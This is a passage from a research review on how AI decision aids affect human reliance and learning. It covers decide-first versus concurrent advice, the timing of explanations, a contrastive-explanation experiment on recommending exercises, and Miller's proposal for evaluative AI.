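In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of the explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. The AI had agreed with every one of them on that case, which was also the easiest in the set. Most of them probably never saw the instruction, though some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

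If the aim is to get the current case right, skipping the explanation of an answer you already believe may be a sensible way to save time. People were right 75.1% of the time when they made their final decision in under two seconds, and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds, though the slow decisions probably included more of the difficult ones.

### When the AI disagrees

Participants in the 2025 analysis switched to the AI's answer in 42.9% of the cases where it disagreed with their first choice. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the advice to 72.3% afterwards, which is about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

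The radiologists were far less willing to change their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. They often spent little time on the advice. Their expertise and the lack of any explanation are plausible reasons. They also had to reconsider 33 findings per image, whereas the people judging students had only one question.

Both studies fit the idea that people anchor on their own answers, but neither proves it. In the 2025 analysis, people who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to abandon it. They may have become attached to a choice they had worked on, as Spillner and colleagues suggest, or they may have found better reasons for it.

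Explanations can overcome this reluctance without making people better at judging the advice. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who got text explanations switched in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience distinguished better between right and wrong advice, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of disagreements respectively. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they illustrate why frequent switching is not necessarily a good sign.

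### Conflicting evidence on overreliance

Testing whether deciding first reduces overreliance requires comparing it with a concurrent design on the same task. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using the student task and a simulated AI. The study randomly assigned 298 people to one of the two designs, with or without an explanation that highlighted the three facts most consistent with the prediction. The decide-first groups are the same size as two groups in the 2025 analysis and probably contain the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

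Deciding first increased overreliance. People who decided first had about 58% higher odds of giving a final answer that matched a wrong recommendation, whether or not they saw an explanation. The AI gave only four wrong recommendations, and everyone saw the same four, so the result could depend heavily on the particular students those recommendations were about. People also had nothing to gain from being right.

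Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on their own choice were more open to the AI's view. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 finding that people switched less after a longer first decision. Alternatively, a recommendation may have more influence when it arrives separately, because people can't miss it and have to respond to it. The experiment did not test either explanation.

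#### How the counting matters

Face matching seems at first to give a different result. In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge 40 pairs of photographs without AI, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 with a form of decide-first design in which they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. The AI was the same real model as before, and it gave no explanations. Participants knew that they would see advice only when the AI disagreed with them.

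| Outcome, as a share of all face pairs | Concurrent design | Decide-first design |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct recommendation | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no recommendation | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| All wrong answers | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Deciding first cut overreliance by more than half if we count only wrong recommendations that people saw and accepted, but this comparison is not quite fair. Someone who would have made the AI's mistake anyway counts as overreliant in the concurrent design, where she sees the wrong recommendation and agrees with it, but not in the decide-first design, where she makes the mistake before the AI is involved.

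Counting every final answer that matched a wrong AI prediction gives 2.12% for the concurrent design and 2.82% for the decide-first design. On pairs the AI got wrong, people were significantly more accurate with concurrent advice. *Not All Trust is the Same*, which also counted final answers, found a difference in the same direction. Each person saw only three wrong AI predictions per design, so neither measure is very precise.

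The evidence on underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, has a similar problem. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. They note that people agreed with correct advice less often when they decided first, but that design showed advice only to people who had just disagreed with it. Across all face pairs, people rejected correct recommendations less often when they decided first. The conclusion fits the experiment with advice on request better than this one.

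#### Physicians thinking aloud

The strongest case for deciding first comes from medicine. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to think aloud while they diagnosed patients. Some got AI advice with the clinical information, some got it after making an initial diagnosis, and some got none. In an earlier outline of the project, *Work Design in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Yin, Ngiam and Teo (2020) proposed using a new AI diagnostic algorithm.

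Physicians who diagnosed before seeing the AI's advice were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least. The same order held for calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. Judging by what the physicians said as they worked, this may be because those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

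Having to think aloud may have made all the physicians more careful than usual. This would not explain the difference between the groups, but a hurried doctor working in silence might therefore benefit less.

The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, largely ignored advice that came after their diagnoses. The physicians could examine the AI's reasons, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores. The people judging students also saw reasons, but had no particular expertise to assess them. Deciding first may therefore work best when people know enough to form a sound judgement and the AI gives reasons they can check against it. The studies differ in many other ways, so testing this hypothesis would require varying expertise and explanations within one experiment.

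### Moving only the explanation

The studies that compare deciding first with seeing the AI's advice from the start change when all of the advice appears. They can't show whether an explanation works better before or after a recommendation, because they either give the two together or leave out the explanation.

In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) varied the timing of the explanation only, giving it to 303 people beforehand, afterwards or at both points. The AI's performance was either biased or unbiased. Explanations given beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explanations given afterwards seemed better when it was unbiased. People who got both tended to report better trust calibration in either case, although the repetition was a concern.

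The finding makes sense because a warning about bias is more useful before someone has accepted the AI's results. But the study measured people's perceptions, including how well they thought they had calibrated their trust. People can believe they trust an AI the right amount and still follow it when it is wrong.

In another of the face-matching experiments, Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen and showed 77 people a score for how similar the two faces were, either automatically or on request. When people had to request the score, they did so on 12.6% of pairs, and they followed the AI less often on those pairs. They probably asked because they already doubted the answer, and seeing the score did not remove the doubt. A written reason might have persuaded more of them, because a single number explains very little.

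There is also some evidence that people benefit from getting relevant facts early. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), a chatbot gave teams information they needed for a decision about developing a new product. Teams that received it in the first half of their discussion made better decisions than those that received it in the second half. A designer worried about anchoring could therefore delay the AI's recommendation but still provide the facts early.

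### The costs of deciding first

#### Good advice ignored

When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, participants in the 2025 analysis kept their wrong answer about half the time, and those in the face-matching experiment did so 40.8% of the time. Deciding first does not explain all of these errors, because people also reject correct advice in concurrent designs.

On findings where experts were likely to agree about the right answer, the radiologists who decided first were 94% accurate when the AI was correct, compared with 96% for those who saw the advice from the start. When the AI was wrong, those who decided first were 66% accurate, compared with 62%. The AI was usually right, so the small loss on correct advice offset the larger gain on wrong advice, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two designs.

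Rejecting correct advice is a bigger problem when the AI is more accurate. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. If a design makes people reject an extra 2% of the correct answers, it causes 18 more mistakes. To break even, it must stop people from following 18 of the 100 wrong answers. If the AI got only 600 right, the same 2% would cause 12 more mistakes, and the design would have to stop people from following only 12 of the 400 wrong answers. Deciding first is therefore easier to justify when the AI is less accurate, or when following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

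#### Time

The extra step of deciding first sometimes makes the task take longer. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, people took an average of 16.4 minutes to finish when they decided first and 13.8 minutes with concurrent advice. The radiologists, however, averaged about three minutes per image in both designs (191 and 189 seconds).

Fogliato and colleagues had expected deciding first to be slower. They suggest that radiologists in the concurrent design may have considered the AI's advice more carefully, which would have used up the time they saved. Individual speeds also varied so much that an experiment with 19 people could easily have missed a real difference.

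#### Dislike

In the 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing, people liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary one, although they relied less on wrong advice when using them. The radiologists reacted similarly. Those who decided first said the AI was useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those with concurrent advice, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. They also rated the AI lower for helping them work faster (2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2), although both groups took about the same time.

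Fogliato and colleagues attribute the dissatisfaction to the effort of reconsidering a diagnosis that felt finished. Someone who has just completed a careful analysis gains little if the AI agrees and has more work to do if it disagrees. People who resent the design might also enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's, which would remove most of the intended benefit.

Deciding first does not always reduce trust. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, people who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI when they had decided first (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.09). Without explanations, there was almost no difference. Reported trust was weakly related to how often people agreed with the AI (correlation 0.25), so these ratings are weak evidence of whether people relied on it appropriately.

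### What lower overreliance implies about learning

People can rely less on wrong advice without learning anything. Someone who ignores the AI completely will never follow a wrong recommendation, but she will be no better at predicting which students drop out. People who have learned the task, or learned when the AI tends to be wrong, would also follow fewer wrong recommendations.

Checking how often people reject correct recommendations would identify those who ignore all the advice, but it would not show whether the others had learned the task. The studies of radiologists, students and faces did not compare people's unaided decisions before and after they used the AI. The available results suggest that either reliance or learning can change without the other. Gajos and Mamykina detected no task learning from a decide-first design in 2022, and in the exercise experiment of 2025 people learned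 more from one kind of explanation without following fewer wrong recommendations.

The time people spend on advice suggests that they concentrate on it when it contradicts them. This is uncommon when the AI is accurate and the task is easy, which is one reason why deciding first may teach less than expected. In the face-matching experiment, the AI disagreed with people's first decisions on only about 15% of pairs.

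Agreement with the AI could even reinforce a mistake. People made the same error as the AI on about a quarter of the face pairs it got wrong. In an ordinary decide-first design, they would then have seen the AI give the same answer, perhaps with a plausible explanation. Without outcome feedback, they could not have discovered that both were wrong.

Decide-first experiments also collect data on learning, but reliance researchers seldom use these data. Every first answer is an unaided decision, so if people are learning the task, their first answers should improve as they work through the cases. Spillner and colleagues recorded the first answers of all 283 participants and reported their accuracy overall and by decision time, but not whether it rose over the 15 cases. They could check this by comparing early and late answers in their existing data, but they would need a group working without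 AI to rule out practice as the cause of any improvement.

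## Explaining the recommended decision against one alternative

Changing when people see AI advice has had mixed effects on how much they learn. In a 2025 experiment with 628 people and a simulated AI, Buçinca and colleagues changed the content of the explanation instead. People who read why the AI's choice was better than a likely human choice learned more than those who read only the reasons for the AI's choice. The gain was modest, and we cannot tell from the experiment which part of the comparison produced it.

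The researchers suspected that one-sided explanations often don't address what the reader doesn't know. Suppose an AI recommends medication A to a doctor who had medication B in mind. A list of A's merits, some of which B may share, leaves the doctor wondering what is wrong with B. In a contrastive explanation, the AI could acknowledge that treatment with B is shorter but add that A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs.

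### The exercise task

Participants read about a fictional person and chose the best exercise for them from aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming. One fictional person, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities.

The researchers wanted a task that anyone could attempt but that still involved weighing competing considerations, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. One of them, an expert in kinesiology (the study of human movement), helped set the criteria. An exercise had to suit the person's fitness, goals and preferences.

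### How the system builds a contrast

The system has four modules. A task model picks the recommendation (the fact), and a human model predicts what people would choose instead (the foil). A contrast module then works out how the two differ, and a presentation module puts the differences into words.

#### The fact

The task model rates how well an exercise fits the person on each feature, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results:

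score = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Each *g* is the fit on one feature, and each *w* is that feature's importance. The features cover intensity, three possible goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility) and two preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). The AI recommends the exercise with the highest score.

The researchers estimated the weights from 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises, which the expert made for 12 fictional people. For people left out of its training, the model's choices matched the expert's in 86% of comparisons on average. In the experiment, the simulated AI gave this model's answer on 10 of the 14 assisted questions and a wrong answer on the other four.

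#### The foil

The human model uses the same features but different weights. The researchers estimated these weights from 100 choices that 20 online workers made without AI help. The foil is the exercise, other than the one the AI recommends, that scores highest with these weights.

This model predicts what an average person would choose and uses no information about the individual participant. The 20 workers often disagreed with one another, which limited how well one model could represent them. The model correctly predicted 69% of pairwise preferences for workers who were not in its training data, compared with about 50% for guessing.

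The words "Many people would choose" introduced the foil to participants and may sometimes have exaggerated its popularity. In a check with 50 new fictional people, the human model and the expert model ranked the same exercise first for 60% of them. When that happened in the experiment, the foil was the human model's second-ranked exercise.

#### The differences

The contrast module compares the two exercises one feature at a time, using the expert's weights for both:

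contrast = (expert weight × fit of the fact) − (expert weight × fit of the foil)

A positive result means the fact is better on that feature, and a negative result means the foil is better. If the result is zero, the explanation leaves the feature out.

The AI recommended pilates for Natalie, and the foil was resistance training. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen to lead to the explanation the researchers published.

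| Feature | Expert weight | Fit of pilates | Fit of resistance training | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity (0 = no penalty) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal: muscle | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Goal: flexibility | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| Preference: indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preference: group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total weighted score | | 6 | 4 | +2 |

Only muscle and flexibility have a nonzero contrast, so the explanation mentions only those two. Suppose the human model gives muscle a weight of 3 and flexibility a weight of 1, with the other weights unchanged. Pilates then scores 4.5 and resistance training scores 5, so the model predicts that people will choose resistance training, which becomes the foil.

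The human weights affect only the choice of foil. In this example, readers probably care too much about muscle and too little about flexibility, but the explanation covers only how the two exercises differ. Readers have to work out for themselves that their priorities were wrong.

#### The wording

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations from a template. Each explanation had to begin with any advantage of the alternative and then give one point for each feature on which the recommended option was better. Natalie's explanation began with the point that resistance training might build muscle better, then gave a single point about how pilates improves flexibility.

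GPT-4 also supplied the everyday facts that connect a feature to a person, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss. The researchers let the other modules determine the reasons so that GPT-4 would have little room to invent any. One researcher checked the explanations by hand and found only occasional confusion between indoor and outdoor preferences.

### The five conditions

For the 14 questions between the two unaided tests, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions:

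- No AI: people worked alone throughout.
- One-sided: people saw the recommendation and all the reasons in its favour.
- Predicted foil: people saw the recommendation and why it was better than the exercise the human model predicted.
- Random foil: the screen looked the same as with a predicted foil, but the researchers picked the foil at random from the other six exercises.
- Contrast after deciding: people made their own choice first, then saw why the AI's choice was better than theirs. If the two choices matched, they saw a one-sided explanation.

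The researchers recruited 800 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and kept 628 for the analysis. They removed people who typically answered in under four seconds or took more than two and a half minutes on any question. In the AI conditions only, they also removed people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time. This may have slightly raised the AI conditions' scores relative to the condition without AI, but it should matter less in comparisons between AI conditions.

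### What people learned

The table gives the average share of correct answers on the final five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five. It also shows how often people chose the AI's answer when it was wrong.

| Condition | Adjusted post-test score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| One-sided | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast after deciding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
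| Predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The researchers made eight comparisons of learning between conditions. If no real differences existed, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive. They therefore used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

After the correction, people in all three contrastive conditions had learned significantly more than people without AI. People with a predicted foil had also learned significantly more than people with one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.02). They had learned more than people with a random foil too, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09). None of the remaining comparisons was significant: one-sided explanations versus no AI, contrast after deciding versus one-sided explanations, and contrast after deciding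 versus a predicted foil.

The difference between 0.47 and 0.39 is 0.4 of a question out of five. People with a predicted foil got about 0.75 more questions right than people who had no AI. These are respectable gains from 14 short explanations, but people with a predicted foil still got more than half of the final questions wrong.

One-sided explanations may have taught people something too. The estimated benefit over no AI was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.57. This benefit was not statistically significant after the correction, even though the interval excludes zero.

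The explanations that improved learning did not clearly worsen decisions made with the AI's help. People shown a predicted foil got 56% of the assisted questions right, and people shown one-sided explanations got 58%. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that contrast did not reduce accuracy, although the data are also compatible with a loss of up to 0.39 standard deviations. Both groups would have scored higher by copying every recommendation.

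People may have scored higher on the final questions without understanding the reasons for the AI's recommendations. The same seven exercises appeared every time, and the human model was less likely than the expert model to choose boxing or aerobics. Someone could therefore have improved just by noticing that the AI recommended these two more often than expected. People who saw one-sided explanations could have noticed this too, so it cannot by itself explain why a predicted foil worked better. But seeing the popular choice beside the AI's choice may have made the pattern easier to notice.

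### What the comparison can isolate

The contrastive explanations named an alternative and left out shared features, and either change might have helped people learn. Naming an alternative could show them why their own idea was wrong, and leaving out shared features could make the decisive one easier to find and remember.

We could separate these effects by testing all four combinations. The wordings here are illustrative.

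| | Shared features left out | Shared features included |
|---|---|---|
| Foil named | "Pilates does more for Natalie's flexibility than resistance training, though less for her muscles." (Tested) | "Both exercises suit her fitness and preferences. Pilates does more for her flexibility, though less for her muscles." (Not tested) |
| Foil not named | "Pilates will greatly improve Natalie's flexibility." (Not tested) | "Pilates suits her fitness, builds muscle, improves flexibility and can take place indoors in a group." (Tested) |

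If the short explanation that names no alternative taught people as much as the contrastive one, designers would not need to predict which alternative each user had in mind. They would only need to know which feature determined the recommendation, although that may depend on the alternative it is compared with.

In theory, explaining a decision against one alternative, or foil, also makes the explanation shorter, as in Miller's example of the spider and the beetle. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) and Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) both describe this as an advantage of naming a foil.

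*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The median length of the contrastive explanations did not increase as the full explanations of the agents' behaviour got longer. On a complicated task, a contrastive explanation might therefore be much shorter than a one-sided one, which would make it even harder to tell whether the foil or the brevity was helping.

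#### Other differences between the explanations

GPT-4 also received different instructions for the two kinds of explanation. For a contrastive explanation, it received the features on which the expert model rated the fact and the foil differently. For a one-sided explanation, it received only the recommended exercise, the description of the person and a general list of what experts consider, and had to infer which features favoured the exercise. The contrastive explanations may have taught more because they contained better information about the expert's priorities.

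People with a predicted foil also read about a disadvantage of the recommended exercise, if it had one, and about what "many people" would supposedly choose. Reading about this popular choice could have made them curious about why the AI disagreed, or warned them against a common mistake. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4 the same expert information and describe the recommended exercise's advantages and disadvantages in both conditions.

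#### What the random foil adds

The random-foil explanations had the same format as the predicted-foil ones, came from the same kind of instructions and also left out shared features. Yet people given random-foil explanations scored 0.41, closer to the 0.39 for one-sided explanations than to the 0.47 for predicted-foil ones. This suggests that it matters which alternative the explanation discusses.

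However, the difference between random and predicted foils was not significant after correction, and none of the eight planned comparisons was between random foils and one-sided explanations. A randomly chosen exercise is probably less similar to the recommended one than the exercise a person would likely choose, so its explanation would have to mention more differences. People may have learned less from random foils because the explanations were less selective.

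Buçinca and colleagues think the experiment may understate the value of a good foil, because even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs. In medicine, a random alternative could be plainly useless or dangerous, and reading about it would waste a doctor's time. They also expect larger gains from foils tailored to the individual.

The system may not need a model of human choices. Designers could use the AI's own second-best option as the foil, as earlier systems often did. When the researchers compared the two methods on fictional people, both methods gave the same exercise 63% of the time. The experiment had no condition with second-best foils, so we do not know whether people would learn less from them.

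### Predicting the alternative someone has in mind

An AI that contrasts its choice with the wrong alternative could fail to answer the person's question. For example, saying that Elizabeth was hot doesn't explain why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out the foil when nobody mentions it. About 50 people read 15 short scenarios, each followed by a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose what the questioner meant, for example why Sally opened the window instead of turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups of about 50 judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

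Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen foils (0.82), followed by judgements of closeness (0.62) and of what could happen next (0.58). The researchers suggest that learning what happened changes which alternatives seem relevant. For instance, after hearing that Sally opened the window, people may infer that she was hot, which makes using the air conditioning a more obvious alternative.

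This could be a problem for the human model in the exercise experiment, which was trained on choices people made before seeing any recommendation. Once people know that the AI recommends pilates, the alternative they wonder about may not be the one they would have chosen on their own. But the 2026 study was about everyday actions and what people think somebody else is asking, so it doesn't show that explaining the decision against a different alternative would have taught participants more.

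Designers could let users name the alternative instead of guessing it, as *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* recommends. For example, a user might ask why the AI chose pilates instead of swimming. The condition that gave the contrast after people decided did something similar, because it used each person's own choice as the alternative.

### Comparing before or after the decision

Post-test scores did not differ significantly between people who decided first, so that their own answer became the foil, and people who saw a predicted foil before deciding. The first group scored 0.43 and the second 0.47, even though a person's own answer should be a more relevant foil than a prediction of what an average person would choose. The two designs may still not be equally good for learning, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 standard deviations in favour of deciding first to 0.43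 in favour of the predicted foil.

People who decided first probably did learn as they went along, since the expert model ranked their first choices gradually higher. The trend was weak (a correlation of magnitude 0.15) and equally strong among their wrong answers alone. Someone could therefore have been making more sensible mistakes without yet getting more questions right, and the post-test scores would not reflect that improvement.

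Deciding first had a clearer effect on how people felt. People who decided first rated their competence, autonomy and connection to the AI lower than people with a predicted foil did, and they rated their competence no higher than people with no AI did. Ratings of enjoyment and mental effort did not differ significantly between conditions.

Buçinca and colleagues had predicted this reaction, reasoning that people may see an AI that criticises every decision as a micromanager. Without help, people usually chose the wrong exercise, so those who decided first would often have read why their answer was worse than the AI's. When the explanation used a predicted foil, the same criticism applied to "many people", which is presumably easier to accept.

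The ratings matter to a company that wants employees to keep using a system, but they are a poor measure of what people learn. People who enjoyed the task more tended to learn very slightly less (correlation −0.09).

The two conditions also differed in more than timing. One contrasted the AI's recommendation with a predicted foil and the other with the person's own choice, and people who decided first got a one-sided explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. To isolate timing, researchers could run a condition in which everyone decides first and then sees the predicted foil, whatever they chose. A condition with one-sided explanations after every decision would test whether contrast improves the decide-first design, from which Gajos and Mamykina detected no learning in 2022.

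### Why overreliance did not fall

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, both with a predicted foil and with one-sided explanations. Across the AI conditions, they got 14% of these questions right, the same as if they had picked one of the seven exercises at random. People without AI got 29% right on the same sort of question.

The researchers had wondered whether contrast would reduce overreliance, because other studies had found that a second suggestion could make people more likely to consider alternatives. They think it didn't here because of how they simulated the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the human model's most likely wrong answer, and the foil was the next most likely wrong answer. Suppose the best exercise is aerobics, but the AI recommends swimming and compares it with bicycling. Even if swimming is better than bicycling, the comparison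 distracts from aerobics.

This way of creating errors probably also inflated the overreliance figures. The wrong recommendations were exercises that people often choose unaided, so some participants would have picked them anyway. The drop from 29% to 14% correct is better evidence that wrong advice made people's choices worse.

People who rejected the recommendation were also more likely to choose the foil in the contrastive conditions than in the one-sided condition, where they never saw it. They chose it at similar rates whether it was predicted or random. The foil was always a wrong answer in this experiment, so people who chose it answered incorrectly whether or not the recommendation was right.

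In real use, the foil might be right when the AI is wrong. If a hospital used its established treatment guidelines as the foil, a doctor who doubted the AI would see a reasonable alternative. The contrastive explanation might then reduce overreliance, although a persuasive argument against the guidelines could increase it. Buçinca and colleagues call for research on cases where the foil is the better option.

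People who decided first were no more resistant to wrong advice (59%). The researchers suggest that a direct argument against someone's own answer may be persuasive enough to cancel any benefit of thinking independently first. They could not test this because no group decided first and then saw one-sided explanations.

### Actively open-minded thinking

Before the task, participants completed a short questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing new evidence against one's own beliefs and taking other opinions seriously. The researchers thought it might matter for contrastive explanations because these present two points of view. They split the participants in each condition into higher and lower scorers and compared how much each group learned.

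| Condition | Higher scorers | Lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| One-sided | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Random foil | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Contrast after deciding | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Predicted foil | 0.52 | 0.42 |

All figures are adjusted post-test scores. With a predicted foil, open-minded people learned significantly more than the others. The difference with a random foil was borderline (*p* = 0.05). For that condition, the paper's text gives the lower scorers' average as 0.42, but its table gives 0.38. The other differences were small and not significant.

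Most of the average advantage of a predicted foil over one-sided explanations therefore seems to come from open-minded people, who scored 0.12 higher with the predicted foil. Less open-minded people scored only 0.04 higher. But the researchers compared the two groups separately within each condition. To show that open-mindedness matters more with contrastive explanations, they would have to test whether the gap between the groups differs between conditions.

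Need for cognition made no significant difference to learning in any condition. With a predicted foil, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.49 and the others scored 0.47. By contrast, the explanation-only design of 2022 helped people high in need for cognition more. Perhaps a contrastive explanation takes less effort to follow because it already contains the comparison, but the reader still has to be willing to accept that the popular answer is wrong.

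### How far the result extends

Buçinca and colleagues ran one experiment on one task. The participants were online workers with no particular expertise in exercise, and they took the final test in the same session. Experts may have fewer gaps in their knowledge for a contrastive explanation to fill, or different gaps that a model of laypeople's choices would not capture. The task also suited learning because each explanation contained facts about exercise that people could reuse. The researchers expect smaller gains in tasks such as hiring, where there is less to learn from each case.

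The explanations contained true facts even when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers warn that a design that helps people learn could also spread misinformation if its explanations were false, a risk they believed nobody had studied. Spitzer and colleagues have since found that incorrect explanations can damage people's later unaided performance, though they did not test contrastive ones. Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI is confident, which would help only if its confidence were a good guide to its accuracy.

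Other recent research has found mixed responses to contrastive explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports that they increased trust and self-rated understanding, but that people preferred them only in some scenarios. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six explanations that varied in contrast and selectivity, and found that contrastive ones were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand. Both results concern people's impressions, which did not match how much they learned in the exercise experiment.

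Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) came closer to measuring learning in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four versions of a chat assistant based on a real language model. One was an ordinary chatbot, and another asked people to explain its answers in their own words. A contrastive version, which drew on the 2025 framework, presented counterarguments and plausible alternatives, and the last gave step-by-step hints. Participants used the assistant to understand an academic concept and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle, and a researcher graded their written answers to a question about each task.

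People learned more with the hints than with the contrastive version or the other two, and they learned the least with the ordinary chatbot, although its users rated their understanding highly. The written answers tested people's understanding of the material they had just discussed, so they don't show whether contrast would have improved later decisions on new cases. Still, the hints required people to attempt each step before seeing the solution, whereas a contrastive explanation in the exercise task gave them the answer straight away.

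## Presenting evidence for several possible decisions

The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment covered two options but still indicated which was better. Other designs give evidence about several possible decisions, sometimes without recommending any of them. In the experiments so far, people followed wrong answers less often when this evidence replaced the AI's recommendation. Adding the evidence to the recommendation made little difference or seemed to make the recommendation more persuasive.

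Researchers have tried four main formats. The table applies them to Natalie, the fictional woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The wording and numbers are illustrative.

| Format | What the person sees | Recommendation in the experiments below |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the top two answers | "Pilates: improves flexibility. Resistance training: builds muscle." | Shown |
| Predicted consequence of each option | "Pilates: fitness score up 8 points. Resistance training: up 6 points." | Shown |
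| A case for and a case against | "For pilates: it would make her more flexible. Against pilates: other exercises build more muscle." | Hidden |
| Evidence on whichever hypothesis the person picks | The person asks about swimming and sees "For: it works most muscles. Against: she prefers group activities." | Hidden |

The last column makes the formats harder to compare. People who see evidence for several options and no recommendation have more to consider and no answer to copy, and either change could affect their decisions.

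### Miller's case against recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Prudence rarely offers an opinion. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

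Miller argues that explainable AI has mostly produced Blusters. He proposes replacing them with "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and does not necessarily recommend one. The tool can still help narrow the options. His example, a tool for diagnosing skin cancer, removes unlikely conditions and gives evidence for and against each plausible one.

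Miller's argument rests on abductive reasoning, in which people notice something puzzling, think of hypotheses that might explain it and look for evidence to choose between them. A doctor with a coughing patient wants to explain the cough, but a conventional AI explanation tells her why the system answered "pneumonia". Miller also draws on research by Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then examine them one at a time. Good decision makers look for evidence against each option as well as for it. Miller fears that a recommendation interrupts this process by fixing people's attention on a single answer.

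People can still fixate on one option when the tool makes no recommendation. A doctor who is already convinced of one diagnosis may ask only about that one, and a tool that waits for her to choose a hypothesis will never show her a disease she has not thought of. Miller expects evidence against her preferred diagnosis to lead her to explore others. That seems reasonable when the evidence is strong, but people often explain away weak evidence against something they believe. A tool that always shows a few plausible options would protect better against fixation, but the user would have less control over what to discuss.

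The show of hands at the talk is also weak evidence of what people would want at work. In the 2021 cognitive forcing experiment, people liked a system less when it made them think first. Miller considers evaluative AI best suited to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of attempts so far to build such a system. They propose a network of arguments that support or attack one another, in which a diagnosis can be both a conclusion drawn from symptoms and a reason for a treatment. The network would rank the options. They do not regard the ranking as a final decision, but a busy user could easily treat the top option as a recommendation.

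A study at a hospital in Norway gives some support to Miller's view. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the developers of an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Clinicians came to trust the system when they could check its predictions against their own assessments, and a simple graph of the predictions helped them do so. But the system gave a risk score, which is close to a recommendation. Clinicians also saw the score only after they had decided on treatment, and only for nine infants. The study is therefore about trust, and cannot show whether evidence without a recommendation leads to better decisions.

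### Measuring the weight of evidence

An evaluative tool needs some way of working out whether a fact supports a hypothesis, and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called the weight of evidence. It compares the probability of seeing a piece of evidence *e* if a hypothesis *h* is true with the probability of seeing it if *h* is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)]

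The weight is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis, negative if the evidence counts against it, and zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

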